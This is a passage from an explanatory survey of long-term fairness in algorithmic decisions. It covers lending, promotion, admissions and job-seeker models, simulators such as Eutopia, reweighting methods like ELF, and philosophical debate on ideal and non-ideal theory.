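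The theorem is less general than its wording suggests, because the proof adds up only the people who would repay in one group and default in the other. Refusing someone who would default in both cuts both tiers by 30 per cent, and the gap with them. In the example, perfect prediction multiplies the average gap by

0.7 + 0.6 × (the sum of the two tiers)

as long as nobody reaches the cap. The gap therefore grows only if the tiers add up to more than 0.5. With tiers of 0.15 and 0.10 it shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.043, but only because both tiers fall, to averages of 0.119 and 0.076.

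A counterfactually fair lender makes the same decision about a person whichever group they belong to. Tang and colleagues prove that this can narrow the gap if aY is 0, so that only the decision affects the tier. By their calculation, the average gap changes by

−(aD / 3) × R + aD / (3(1 + aD)³) × S

where R and S are the shares of people whom the lender refuses and approves, again counting only those who would repay in one group and default in the other. The gap narrows if S is less than (1 + aD)³ times R. With aD = 0.2, that means fewer than about 1.7 approvals for every refusal, and even with the strongest effect the model allows, fewer than about 3.4.

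In this formula, approvals widen the average gap, so all of the narrowing comes from refusals. Refusing the person in the example lowers their tiers from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.48 and 0.32, which narrows the gap from 0.20 to 0.16. A lender that refused everyone would be counterfactually fair and would shrink the gap by a fifth in every round. After ten rounds the gap would be about 0.02, which would look like success if progress were measured only by the gap, but the tiers would have fallen to 0.06 and 0.04.

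### Twenty rounds with credit scores

Tang and colleagues also simulated 20 rounds of lending with the FICO data that Liu and colleagues used. They used each group's distribution of credit scores as its initial distribution of tiers, and retrained a counterfactually fair predictor after every round. The gap between the groups' tiers shrank at first but grew again from about round 12. With a predictor trained only for accuracy, they saw no clear sign that the gap was shrinking. In separate simulations with artificial data, perfect prediction widened the gap over 20 rounds.

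Someone who stopped the evaluation after ten rounds would have recommended the counterfactually fair policy and seen no sign of the later reversal. Tang and colleagues don't identify what causes the reversal. They say only that the policy can reduce the gap if the dynamics and the state of the population at each round meet certain conditions. The real credit scores supply only the starting point, and the assumed update produces everything after that.

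### What happens if the lender approves everyone

One test of the assumed update is to have the lender approve every applicant in every round. With aD = 0.2 and aY = 0.1, every tier rises by at least 10 per cent a round until it reaches 1. A person who starts at 0.4 reaches 1 within ten rounds, and a person who starts at 0.1 does so within 25. Someone with a tier of 1 always repays, so they stay there. Everyone ends up with the same tier, so this policy meets the model's long-term goal without a fairness constraint, data or a forecast.

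The same policy widens the gap in the first round, when the tiers of 0.6 and 0.4 rise on average to 0.73 and 0.47. Someone who analyzed only that round would advise against the policy, even though it removes the gap by round ten.

The result also depends on the loan affecting a borrower's tier more than repayment does. If aD is 0.1 and aY is 0.2, an approved borrower's tier rises by 30 per cent if they would repay and falls by 10 per cent if they would default. On average, it falls for anyone with a tier below 0.25. Universal approval then tends to raise people who start at 0.6 to the cap and lower those who start at 0.2.

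The tier model shows that a one-off correction can fail, but it is a poor guide to choosing a lending policy. With the first set of numbers, lending to everyone comes out best, even though this would lower scores in Liu and colleagues' model. The tier model also leaves out what defaults cost the lender, and its cap makes people equal partly because differences above it are not counted. Tang and colleagues present the model as a way to study such problems rather than a general framework, and note that it suits repeated applications better than once-in-a-lifetime decisions such as college admission.

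Scores also have an upper limit in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (Jabbari and Wang, 2026), where a policy is fair if the groups' mean scores afterwards differ by no more than a chosen amount. The price of fairness is the largest share of the decision-maker's profit that this requirement can cost. In a single round, the price can approach 100 per cent as the permitted difference approaches zero, even if the two groups start out almost identical. Over many rounds, the price can be low. The decision-maker invests in people who are unprofitable at first but likely to improve, like the loan applicants between the borrower's and the bank's break-even points, and the gap can vanish. Some of this convergence may come from the limit on scores, which gives those behind a chance to catch up.

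### Affirmative action and employers' beliefs

In the models above, people respond to decisions according to a fixed formula. But people may also look ahead and decide whether preparing for an opportunity is worthwhile. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) studies affirmative action when people make this choice. In its model, affirmative action requires employers to promote the same share of each group.

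Workers first decide whether to pay for training, which costs some of them more than others. Employers can't see who has trained, only each worker's group and an imperfect test result. They set each group's standard based on how many of its members they believe are qualified. That standard determines how much training improves a member's chances of meeting it, and so how many members train. In equilibrium, the employers' beliefs are correct.

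Two identical groups can end up in different equilibria. If employers expect few members of a group to be qualified, they set a high standard for that group, training pays off less often, and few members train. A single employer can't break this cycle, because workers don't know which employer they will meet and so don't respond to any one employer's policy.

Coate and Loury show that affirmative action may end such a stereotype or make it worse. The following invented numbers fit their model. Qualified workers pass the test 40 per cent of the time, unqualified workers fail it 80 per cent of the time, and all other results are unclear. An employer gains 1 by promoting a qualified worker and loses 4 by promoting an unqualified one. The minority group makes up a tenth of the workforce. Promotion is worth 1 to every worker, and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so if training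 raises the chance of promotion by 80 percentage points, 80 per cent of workers train.

| | Chance of promotion if qualified | Chance of promotion if unqualified | Share who train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, before and after the policy | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Minority before the policy | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| Minority after the policy, good outcome | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Minority after the policy, bad outcome | 100% | 80% | 20% |

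Before the policy, employers promote majority workers with unclear results because 92 per cent of them are qualified. Only two thirds of minority workers with unclear results are qualified, so promoting them would lose money.

The policy then requires employers to promote 84 per cent of minority workers, the same share as in the majority. If employers come to expect the same share of qualified workers in both groups, they apply the same standard to both, and minority workers train as often as majority workers. The government can then withdraw the policy without changing this outcome.

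But employers may go on expecting few minority workers to train. To reach 84 per cent, they then promote every minority worker with a pass or an unclear result and three quarters of those who failed. Minority workers now have an 80 per cent chance of promotion without training, so only a fifth of them train, which confirms the employers' belief. Employers could also equalise the rates by promoting fewer majority workers, but that would cost them more because the majority is so large. Coate and Loury say that such employers patronise the minority. If the government withdrew the policy, the minority would lose most of its promotions.

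They also prove that every equilibrium is free of stereotypes if raising the standard for a group always lowers the share of the group that employers promote, even after counting its effect on training. Equal promotion rates then imply equal standards. The condition fails in the example, where employers promote 84 per cent of a group both under a moderate standard and under one so low that few people train. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest that affirmative action will eliminate stereotypes if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentives are strongest.

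They think rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable than making employers promote them. Direct rewards would strengthen workers' incentive to train, whereas a quota can weaken it.

An alternative is to use the same standard for everyone. In Coate and Loury's model, this would work because it gives both groups the same incentive, but a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer sees. The model also assumes that the groups start out identical. *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions* considers stereotypes that result from social inequality and finds that they can persist under group-blind admissions. Eliminating them would require a higher standard for disadvantaged students, so removing stereotypes is a doubtful goal for a school to pursue on its own.

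### The same constraint with opposite effects

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, studied how people respond after a decision, when the institution can't see who is qualified. An accepted person may get better resources, which Zhang and colleagues call the leg-up effect, or may feel less need to make an effort, which they call lack of motivation. The share of a group that is qualified in the next round is

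(unqualified share × chance of becoming qualified) + (qualified share × chance of staying qualified)

and both chances depend on how many people the institution accepts.

Suppose a strict rule accepts 40 per cent of a group's qualified members and 10 per cent of its unqualified ones, while a lenient rule accepts 60 and 30 per cent. The table tracks the qualified share under each rule until it stops changing, with invented probabilities and fixed acceptance rates.

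| | Leg-up | Lack of motivation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being qualified next time: unqualified and refused | 10% | 30% |
| Unqualified and accepted | 30% | 10% |
| Qualified and refused | 60% | 90% |
| Qualified and accepted | 90% | 60% |
| Final qualified share under the strict rule | 30% | 56% |
| Final qualified share under the lenient rule | 42% | 46% |

A fairness constraint typically makes the institution more lenient towards the disadvantaged group and stricter towards the other. Zhang and colleagues consider the case where equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, but the groups respond differently to decisions. They prove that when the leg-up effect dominates in both groups, demographic parity and equal opportunity narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged. When lack of motivation dominates instead, these constraints widen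 the gap or leave it unchanged. The disadvantaged group never overtakes the other in either case. These results assume that the population can settle in only one state.

Biased scores change the result. Suppose both groups respond alike and benefit from a leg-up, but unqualified members of the disadvantaged group tend to score lower than unqualified members of the other. If accepting a qualified person is profitable enough, equal opportunity always narrows the gap in qualification rates, while demographic parity may narrow it or may leave the other group with the lower rate. If two groups would have become equally qualified under an unconstrained policy, but equally qualified people score differently in the two groups, either constraint creates a gap.

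Zhang and colleagues simulated loan repayment with the FICO data, assuming a leg-up effect. Demographic parity generally brought Black and white borrowers closer to equality than equal opportunity did. Equal opportunity could even increase inequality when applicants who would have repaid were refused loans and were then unlikely to remain able to repay. In the one-step experiments, however, demographic parity was the criterion most likely to lower Black applicants' average scores, so the ranking of two criteria on the same data can reverse depending on how decisions are assumed to affect borrowers over time.

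Zhang and colleagues used the COMPAS data to simulate courts that imprison people whom a model rates as likely to reoffend. In 29 per cent of the 125 versions in which prison made reoffending less likely, the reoffending rate kept swinging up and down instead of settling. This may be because a high rate leads to more imprisonment, which lowers the rate, which then leads to less imprisonment.

An institution that doesn't know which effect dominates can't tell from a single dataset whether to relax or tighten its standards. A rule more lenient than the most profitable fair one raises qualification in both groups when there is a leg-up effect, while a stricter rule does so when there is lack of motivation. Helping people directly, for instance by training borrowers or supporting people after a refusal, is safer because Zhang and colleagues prove that increasing any of the four chances in the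 table always raises the group's final qualification rate. They cite studies of group lending in which training and good leadership improved repayment.

The lack of motivation in this model resembles the bad outcome in Coate and Loury's model. But their workers train less because they expect to succeed without training, and a worker who must train before applying may respond differently from a borrower who already has the loan.

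### Parity that does not last

Even if decisions eventually make two groups equal, the groups may not stay equal. Tang and colleagues state that once tiers are independent of group, a lender can keep them independent by satisfying demographic parity. This is true if the lender approves the same share of each group at every tier. But demographic parity also allows the lender to approve the upper half of one group and the lower half of the other, and after one round of such decisions the tiers would differ between groups again. Hardt and colleagues had pointed out this problem of careful selection in one group and careless selection in the other.

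Consistent decisions and balanced probabilities don't guarantee equal results in a finite population. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models a college that admits students over many generations. The students come from two groups of equal size, and each person is either a high type, with good prospects, or a low type. The college admits high types first and gives any remaining places to low types. Within each type, it admits both groups at the same rate.

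Each person who attends college has a high-type successor in the next generation with probability p. High types who don't attend have one with a much lower probability, q, and low types who don't attend never have one. In this version, neither group ever has an advantage over the other.

On average, the groups converge from any starting point. If the college has places for 30 per cent of the population and p is 0.9, both groups end up with 27 per cent high types, even if they began with 10 and 70 per cent. By then there are slightly fewer high types than places, so the leftover places go to low types. The group that is behind has more low types, so it gets more of these places and catches up.

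The model's equations imply that, near the end state, the gap between the groups shrinks by about 14 per cent per generation, so it halves in roughly five generations. If college were almost certain to produce a high type, with p at 0.99, halving the gap would take about 48 generations. Past discrimination affects later generations for longer when college passes on advantage more reliably, even when admissions are fair.

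Chance also keeps creating new gaps. In Pokharel and colleagues' simulations with 100 people in each group and places for 10 per cent, the largest gap over 100 generations was, on average, about 10 percentage points. The maximum possible gap was 20 points, which would occur if there were as many high types as places and all of them belonged to one group. With ten people in each group, and so only two places per generation, the largest gap came close to that maximum. In large populations these chance gaps almost disappear. Pokharel and colleagues therefore think that they matter less for university admissions than for promotions within a firm or fellowships with a handful of winners.

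It is debatable whether a chance gap is unjust, since each group is equally likely to be ahead. But members of the group that is behind may stay behind for their whole lives, and it doesn't help them that their descendants may be ahead. The result also makes a gap in a small organisation harder to interpret, because such a gap can arise without any past or present discrimination.

The gap becomes permanent if the group that is ahead gets even a small additional benefit. Pokharel and colleagues add an "affinity advantage", in which members of the leading group who don't get into college still have a slightly higher chance of a high-type successor, for instance because they know more successful people who can help them find work. The opportunity hoarding that Tilly described could have this effect.

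When there are places for 30 per cent of the population, p is 0.9 and q is zero, an affinity advantage of 3 percentage points is enough to sustain a difference between the groups. Solving the model's equations for this case gives about 35 per cent high types in the leading group and 20 per cent in the other. If the advantage is 15 percentage points or more, the group that is behind ends up with no high types and no places. These calculations assume that the same group stays ahead. In a small population, the other group could take the lead by chance and gain the advantage that comes with it.

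Pokharel and colleagues checked this with a more detailed simulation in which ability varies continuously and each group has 500 members. Without an affinity advantage, each group received about half of the places in the long run. With an average advantage of 0.06 standard deviations of initial ability, the leading group received about 60 per cent, and with 0.24 or more it often received over 70 per cent. Adding places made the split more equal but did not remove the difference.

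## Choosing decisions by their long-run effects

Models of repeated decisions lead to different policies because they are based on different assumptions about dynamics. A lender that wants to choose a rule by its effects over many years must therefore specify how loans change people, how people respond, and what long-run result it wants.

### Causal graphs over time

Creager and colleagues extend the lending graph to many years by repeating its last equation every year:

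X(t+1) = f(X(t), D(t), Y(t))

Group membership directly affects only the first of a person's scores. It affects later scores indirectly for as long as the person borrows, because it influences whether they repay each year and can influence the lender's decisions.

If the lender knows all the equations, it can simulate a population for ten years under each rule and compare the results. This kind of study goes back to *Fairness Is Not Static* (D'Amour and colleagues, 2020), which simulated lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention. It used Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of components for building simple simulations, and later researchers have reused the software's lending model.

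A simulation can also show how much an error in the equations matters. In one test, Creager and colleagues had a simulated bank that follows equal opportunity use repayment rates that ignored group differences. In another, they made the borrowers themselves repay at those rates. The bank's profits hardly changed over several rounds in either test, but the groups' average scores changed more, especially in the second. A bank that checks its model only against its profits could therefore miss errors that matter to its borrowers.

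If the lender doesn't know the equations, it has to estimate them from its records. Suppose 100 people with a score of 600 applied last year and the bank lent to ten of them at random. A regression fitted mostly to higher scores predicts a loss of 1 per loan at this score, but the ten actual loans lost only 0.5 on average. Creager and colleagues use a "doubly robust" estimator, which starts from the regression and corrects it with the loans that the bank did make:

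estimate = average of [predicted profit + C × (actual profit − predicted profit) / P]

C is 1 if the old decision matches the one the new rule would make and 0 otherwise, and P is the probability of a match. If the new rule lends to everyone at 600, P is 0.1, so each of the ten loans represents ten applicants. The correction adds 0.5, which brings the estimate to a loss of 0.5 per loan.

In their simulated lending data, this estimator was more accurate than plain regression for both groups at every cut-off they tried. It also led to better choices when they searched for the cut-offs that best balanced profit and equal opportunity. The estimator requires that the old decisions depended only on what the records contain, here the score and the group, and that the old rule was partly random. The second condition matters because a bank that refused everybody below 620 would have no loans at 600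 to learn from.

### Adding up the years

Researchers often describe repeated lending as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. Gohar and colleagues list its parts: a state, such as the applicant's score; an action, which is to lend or refuse; a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state; and a reward, such as the bank's profit, which follows every action. The aim is to find the policy with the highest total reward, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less.

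Suppose that repaying a loan lifts anyone's repayment probability to 0.9, where it stays while they keep repaying, and that the bank never lends again to a person who defaults. The bank earns 1 or loses 4 per loan, as before, and its discount factor is 0.9. A borrower at 0.9 earns it 0.5 this year on average and has a 90 per cent chance of remaining a customer, so that borrower's total value is

V = 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V

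which gives V ≈ 2.63. A first loan to someone with repayment probability p is then worth 5p − 4 now and 0.9 × p × 2.63 later, and the total is positive if p is above 0.54. So a very patient bank would lend not only to people between 2/3 and 0.8 but also to some below 2/3, whose first loan lowers their score on average.

The analyst also has to decide whose long-run results should count. Gohar and colleagues describe a proposal called return parity, which requires the expected total reward from two groups to be nearly equal. If the reward is the bank's profit, the bank earns about the same from both groups, which may not help either group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the bank and the applicants separate utilities and measures unfairness by the gap in applicants' expected utility. Its method requires fairness at every step, but lets the bank steer the population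 towards a state in which fairness costs less profit.

### When the policy changes who applies

The transition rule in an ordinary Markov decision process stays the same whichever policy the bank adopts. Performative prediction drops this assumption, so the population can respond to the policy as a whole. For instance, people might hear that a bank rarely lends in their district and stop applying.

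A bank that keeps retraining its model can get stuck with a policy that is worse in the long run. Suppose that while the bank refuses everyone in a district, 70 per cent of the residents would repay, so a loan there would lose 0.5 on average. If the bank lent to everyone, local businesses would recover, 90 per cent would repay, and a loan would earn 0.5 on average. A bank that starts by refusing everyone will find in each new survey that refusing is still its best choice. Refusing everyone is therefore performatively stable, meaning that it is the best response to the population it has produced. Lending to everyone is performatively optimal, meaning that it does best once we count its effect on the population.

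Creager and colleagues redraw a 2018 example by Hashimoto and colleagues in which people leave a service that often misclassifies them. As poorly served groups shrink, the service's overall accuracy can rise because fewer of the people it misclassifies remain, so an analyst who tracked only accuracy could mistake their departure for an improvement.

Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, object to repairing the ordinary model by treating people's willingness to apply as part of the state, because the bank can't observe this willingness. A group that stops applying also disappears from the records, so two policies can look identical in the data while having different effects on that group.

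### Equal gains in qualification

*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* proposes that a policy should improve people's qualifications by the same amount in each group. If V(s) is the expected total gain of people in group s over the whole period, the condition, called qualification gain parity, is

E[V(s⁺)] − E[V(s⁻)] = 0

where s⁺ is the advantaged group and s⁻ the other.

To find the source of a difference in gains, the paper compares the actual policy with two hypothetical ones. The first refuses everyone. Under the second, people's scores develop as they would under the actual policy, but each year the analyst counts only what each person would gain that year if refused.

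For example, suppose that scores above 700 rise by 10 points a year without a loan, because better-off people find it easier to pay their bills, and that lower scores stay the same. An applicant with 640 points gets a loan, repays it and reaches 715. The next year the bank refuses her, and her score rises to 725. Her gain of 85 has three parts:

- The direct effect of the policy is 75, from the loan itself.
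- The delayed effect is 10, because the loan took her above 700, where scores rise by themselves.
- The "spurious" effect, which is what she would have gained if the bank had refused her both times, is 0.

An applicant from the other group who started at 720 and never got a loan would gain 20 points, all of them spurious. The first applicant gained 65 more, and the analyst can see that the policy added 85 points and the environment subtracted 20.

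Benefit fairness, the short-term condition mentioned earlier, requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever their group. This makes the direct effects equal if potential gains have the same distribution in both groups throughout the process. But if people in one group tend to have more to gain, the lender has to choose between benefit fairness and equal direct effects.

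The experiments used the lending simulation from D'Amour and colleagues, with repayment probabilities estimated from two real loan datasets. A program learned a lending policy by reinforcement learning, trying out decisions and moving towards those with higher rewards. The researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward when the groups' gains differed. In all three settings, the gap in gains was smaller than under three comparison methods, and profit stayed fairly competitive. Adding a penalty for violating benefit fairness tended to reduce profit. Training mostly shrank the direct effect and changed the delayed effect less. This makes sense because a lender can change its approvals at once but has only indirect control over how people's new scores affect them.

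Equal gains have two limits as a goal. If scores don't change without loans, a bank that refuses everyone satisfies the condition, so the incentive to lend has to come from something else, in this case profit. Equal gains also preserve the initial gap between the groups. To address this, the paper adds an imaginary year in which both groups have the same qualifications and counts the initial gap as a difference in gains from that year. With this change, the groups' qualifications ended up closer together than under the comparison methods.

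### The Eutopia simulator

Palit and colleagues built the lending simulator Eutopia to model how a bank's decisions affect who applies, which ordinary models leave out. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth estimated from the Adult income data. The men are about $13,000 richer on average.

At each step, some people apply for loans and the bank decides whether to approve them. If a borrower repays, the borrower gains 17 per cent of the loan and the bank earns 18 per cent interest. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses the whole loan and the borrower loses nothing. Each approval briefly makes further applications from the same group more likely. A group also applies more when it is rich relative to the population, so a group that gets ahead tends to pull further ahead. If the bank approves everyone, men end up $3.3 million richer than women on average, even though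 the bank treats every applicant alike.

Palit and colleagues trained lending policies that weigh profit against fairness. Some aimed for equal outcomes, measured by the groups' average wealth, and others for equal opportunity, measured by approval rates among creditworthy applicants. The fairness term either penalised the gap between the groups or rewarded improvement for the worse-off group. The table compares these policies with one that only maximised profit, and omits a third version of the fairness term that rewarded the groups' total. The profit-only policy ended with a wealth gap of $1.2 million.

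| Fairness goal | Share of maximum profit kept | Final wealth gap | Men never served | Women never served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity, penalty on the gap | 99% | $1,087,000 | 24% | 21% |
| Equal opportunity, reward for the worse-off group | 90% | $208,000 | 26% | 15% |
| Equal outcomes, adjustable penalty on the gap | 17% | $72,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Equal outcomes, fixed penalty on the gap | 66% | $47,000 | 1% | 1% |
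| Equal outcomes, reward for the worse-off group | 17% | $3,082,000, with women ahead | 0% | 0% |

With a penalty on the gap between men's and women's approval rates, the bank soon equalized the rates and from then on behaved almost like a bank that maximizes only profit. But the men were richer and applied more, and by the end they had filed four times as many applications and received four times as many loans per person. A penalty on the wealth gap continued to affect the bank's decisions because that gap keeps reopening.

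Palit and colleagues recommend penalising the wealth gap and emphasise that this keeps two thirds of the profit and leaves almost nobody without a loan. Both results are for the fixed penalty, whose strength they chose in advance. The adjustable penalty, which rises whenever the gap exceeds a limit, left nobody without a loan but kept only a sixth of the profit. It also spread loans far more evenly within each group.

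### What the Eutopia result depends on

The last row of the table shows that aiming at outcomes isn't enough. The bank kept favouring women after they had overtaken the men, apparently because its objective didn't effectively discourage this. The success of equal outcomes in this simulator therefore depends on penalising a gap in either direction.

Three of the simulator's assumptions also favour the recommended policy:

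- A default does the borrower no harm, so lending to everybody has no victims among the borrowers. In the model by Liu and colleagues, serving the least reliable applicants would hurt many of them.
- Men and women have the same range of default risks, and these never change. The bank can lend equally to both groups without taking on more risk in either. If women's lower wealth made them riskier borrowers, closing the gap would cost more profit.
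- Richer groups apply more often. Without this, equal approval rates would lead to more equal numbers of loans, and equal opportunity would look better.

The test of equal opportunity is also unusual because it defines creditworthiness separately from repayment. A person counts as creditworthy if their income, as predicted from the data, is above $50,000, and this label never changes. The simulator sets the chance of repayment by a person's wealth rank within their group. So the policy equalises approval rates among people with high predicted incomes, who are not the same as the people who would repay.

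The result depends on how strong the feedback is. Palit and colleagues doubled both the effect of approvals on applications and the gain from repaid loans, then ran the adjustable penalty again. The average gap rose from $252,000 to $1.2 million, and the penalty controlled the gap in only some runs. The table shows $72,000 rather than $252,000 for the original setting because it averages each group's wealth over ten runs before comparing the groups, so runs in which men are wealthier partly cancel runs in which women are. The same cancelling affects the $208,000 gap for equal opportunity, whose runs varied by about $1.3 million.

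Palit and colleagues also conclude that the bank needs a learning method that anticipates how the population will respond. Their main comparison supports this, since an ordinary method mostly learned to approve nearly everyone. But their appendix shows that a bank in Eutopia can nearly close the gap between groups without anticipating the response. Another ordinary method, soft actor-critic, reached a gap of only $8,000 with the adjustable penalty and kept 70 per cent of the maximum profit. It used nearly the same cut-off for men and women and lent mainly to the richer members of each group.

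They present the simulator as a way to compare policies, not as a universal solution. Other simulations make different assumptions about who applies. In Eutopia, a refusal doesn't in itself discourage anyone from applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues let applicants give up after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fared.

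### How a wrong assumption reverses the recommendation

The lending model assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. Suppose an analyst uses the model to advise a regulator on the five-band disadvantaged group from the earlier example. Without a fairness criterion, the bank lends to 20 per cent of the group. Demographic parity would raise that share to 80 per cent if the group is small.

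Now suppose that each refusal actually lowers a score by 50 points, because refused applicants try other lenders and every credit check counts against them. The change in the group's mean score is then:

| Acceptance rate | If a refusal costs nothing | If a refusal costs 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no criterion) | +10.5 | −29.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 | −15.75 |
| 60% | +11.25 | −8.75 |
| 80% (demographic parity) | −0.75 | −10.75 |
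| 100% | −21.75 | −21.75 |

When the harm from refusals is counted, the group loses 29.5 points without demographic parity and only 10.75 with it. An analyst who thinks refusals do no harm will advise against the criterion, because under that assumption it turns a gain of 10.5 points into a small loss. The two policies are equally good when a refusal causes a loss of 18.75 points, so the advice depends on whether the true loss is above or below that. Counting the harm also raises the best acceptance rate from 40 to 60 per cent.

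A bank could estimate the true figure without making any new loans, because credit bureaus keep scoring the people it refuses. But it would have to separate the effect of the refusal from whatever else was already lowering those people's scores.

*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to find such sensitive assumptions before a system goes into use. The developer lists the choices under their control, such as the approval cut-off, and the facts they are unsure about, such as how far a refusal or a default lowers a score. The program simulates each combination many times and ranks the listed items by their influence on long-run unfairness. The aim is to show developers which facts to measure and monitor, not to predict what will happen. However, the ranking omits any response that nobody thought to list.

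### What the records leave out

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* includes the missing outcomes of refused applicants in the long-run problem. These missing outcomes already make equal opportunity hard to measure, and the bank also needs them to learn how people's finances develop. If the bank underestimates how likely a group is to repay, it refuses the people whose repayments would have corrected the estimate, so the gap in the data persists.

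Records also provide little evidence about policies that nobody has tried. Palit and colleagues point out that an ordinary credit dataset is collected under one acceptance rule, so it can't show how applications would change under another. Random variation in past decisions helps with only part of this problem. If a bank lends to a few random applicants below its cut-off, it learns how those people handle a loan, but not how a whole district would respond to hearing that the bank had permanently lowered its cut-off. To learn that, the bank would have to try the policy on an entire district, which raises the question of whether it may experiment on applicants at all.

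Other institutions can change the effect of a decision too. Creager and colleagues simulated a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600 to help people get loans. When the bank's cut-off for the disadvantaged group was below 600, the group's average outcome got worse, because the bank lent to people whose raised scores made them look reliable but who then defaulted. A bank following demographic parity was more prone to this than one following equal opportunity, because it made more loans to people with inflated scores.

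The same difficulty arises with help for job seekers. The Austrian employment service introduced a system that predicts each person's prospects, intending to concentrate support on people with middling prospects. Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling the long-term fairness dynamics of data-driven targeted help on job seekers*, built a simplified model inspired by it. Employers in the model see two skills, whereas the agency sees only one and can guess the other from a person's group. Using the group makes the agency's predictions more accurate on average, but two people with the same record can then get different help because of their group. Scher and colleagues compared agencies that do and don't use the group, in labour markets with and without biased employers. They concluded that nobody can assess the long-term effects of such a system without carefully modelling the surrounding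 labour market. They had to use synthetic data because open data were lacking.

Finally, the analyst has to choose how long to run the simulation. In Eutopia, the wealth gap under equal opportunity stayed below $150,000 for the first 900 of 3,000 episodes, even in the version where it ended above $1 million. In the tier simulation, a gap that had been shrinking began to grow after about twelve rounds. Both cases favour a long simulation. But Gohar and colleagues note a practical reason for studying a single step, which is that other influences may outweigh the decision over longer periods. Errors in the equations also have more time to accumulate. A long simulation is therefore better for showing that a policy could go wrong than for predicting the size of a gap in thirty years.

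### Statistical guarantees on delayed effects

If a bank has recorded what happened to people some time after its decisions, it may be able to avoid modelling how those decisions affect people over time. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, ELF, for this situation. The user chooses a measure of delayed impact, such as a person's savings rate two years after applying, and a condition on that measure, for instance that a new model must not lower its average for either race compared with the old model.

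ELF estimates the effect of the new model by reweighting the old records:

estimated impact = observed impact × (new model's probability of the recorded prediction / old model's probability of it)

Suppose the old model approved people with a certain file 10 per cent of the time and the new one would approve them 50 per cent of the time. Each approved person with that file in the records then counts five times, and each refused person with that file counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, times. The algorithm uses one part of the data to choose a model and the other part to test it. It returns the model only if a statistical bound indicates with, for example, 90 per cent confidence that the model meets the condition. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found".

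The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the old model had some chance of making every prediction the new one might make. Weber and colleagues say that many classifiers meet this requirement because they give every label some probability. But the bank must also have drawn its decisions at random according to those probabilities, rather than applying a fixed cut-off to them.

The same file and the same prediction must also lead to the same later results whichever model is in use. This excludes the performative case, where people respond to a policy as a whole. The world must also not have changed since the bank collected the records. Weber and colleagues admit that this is a particular problem for delayed effects, since measuring a decision's effect after ten years requires records that are at least ten years old.

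Reweighting also becomes less reliable over repeated decisions. If an analyst extended the method to ten rounds and a person's weight was five in each, their combined weight would be nearly ten million, and a handful of people could determine the result.

Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care. They trained models to predict who would have a full-time job after leaving care, supposing that such predictions might influence who gets financial aid. In 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that violated the condition for Black or white youth. Methods that enforce static criteria, such as demographic parity, always violated it for Black youth. With 1,000 records, ELF's models were 83 per cent accurate, compared with over 90 per cent for the other methods, and the difference narrowed with more data. With about 4,000 records, ELF found an acceptable model 91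 per cent of the time.

The people in these records are real, but Weber and colleagues generated the delayed impacts with a formula. In the main experiment, it was

impact = 0.9 × prediction + 0.1 × random noise

where the prediction is 1 for a job and 0 for no job, and the noise has a lower average for Black youth. On average, then, a new model meets the condition exactly when it predicts a job for each race at least as often as the old model did. The experiment confirms that the algorithm can enforce a condition of this kind from past records, but it can't show what such predictions do to young people's lives.

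The lending studies have the same weakness. Research on ban-the-box laws comes closer to what dynamic analysis needs because it tracked actual employment for years after a rule changed.

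## What is owed to present applicants and to future populations

If a bank knew exactly how its loans would affect people over the next thirty years, it would still have to decide whom its policy should serve. It might be able to close a gap between two groups sooner by refusing some applicants it would otherwise accept. Whether it may do so is a moral question, and philosophers who disagree about how to respond to injustice may answer it differently.

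### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Ideal theorists begin by describing a perfectly just society. John Rawls, the best known of them, worked out principles for a society in which nearly everyone does what justice requires. He thought such principles give reformers a goal and a standard for judging existing institutions. Non-ideal theorists begin with an injustice that people complain about, look for its causes, and ask who is able and obliged to change them.

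Elizabeth Anderson defends the non-ideal approach in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), using colour-blindness as an example. Officials in a perfectly just society might have no reason to notice anyone's race. Someone who judges the present by that standard will see affirmative action as unjust and want to end it. But ending it would leave in place the disadvantages it was meant to address, so a society can move closer to the ideal in one respect while becoming less just.

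Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, apply this debate to prediction. They describe most work on algorithmic fairness as small-scale ideal theory, in which researchers imagine a fair allocation, write a formula for how far a model departs from it, and adjust the model until the difference is small. The formula can hide why a gap exists. In US higher education, East Asian students are over-represented compared with white students, and white students compared with Black students. Demographic parity counts both gaps as violations, although the first arose despite discrimination against Asian people and the second because of discrimination against Black people.

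Closing a gap can also hurt people it was meant to help. Fazelpour and Lipton recall an experiment with graduate admissions in computer science, in which an algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using sex in its decisions. It did so by favouring subfields that more women choose, such as human-computer interaction. This disadvantaged women who applied in machine learning, which fewer women choose.

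They also complain that such formulas don't show who is responsible. Suppose race affects schooling and schooling affects an employer's forecast. A causal analysis may measure the whole effect correctly without settling how much of the wrong is the school's, how much is the employer's, or what the employer should do about it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

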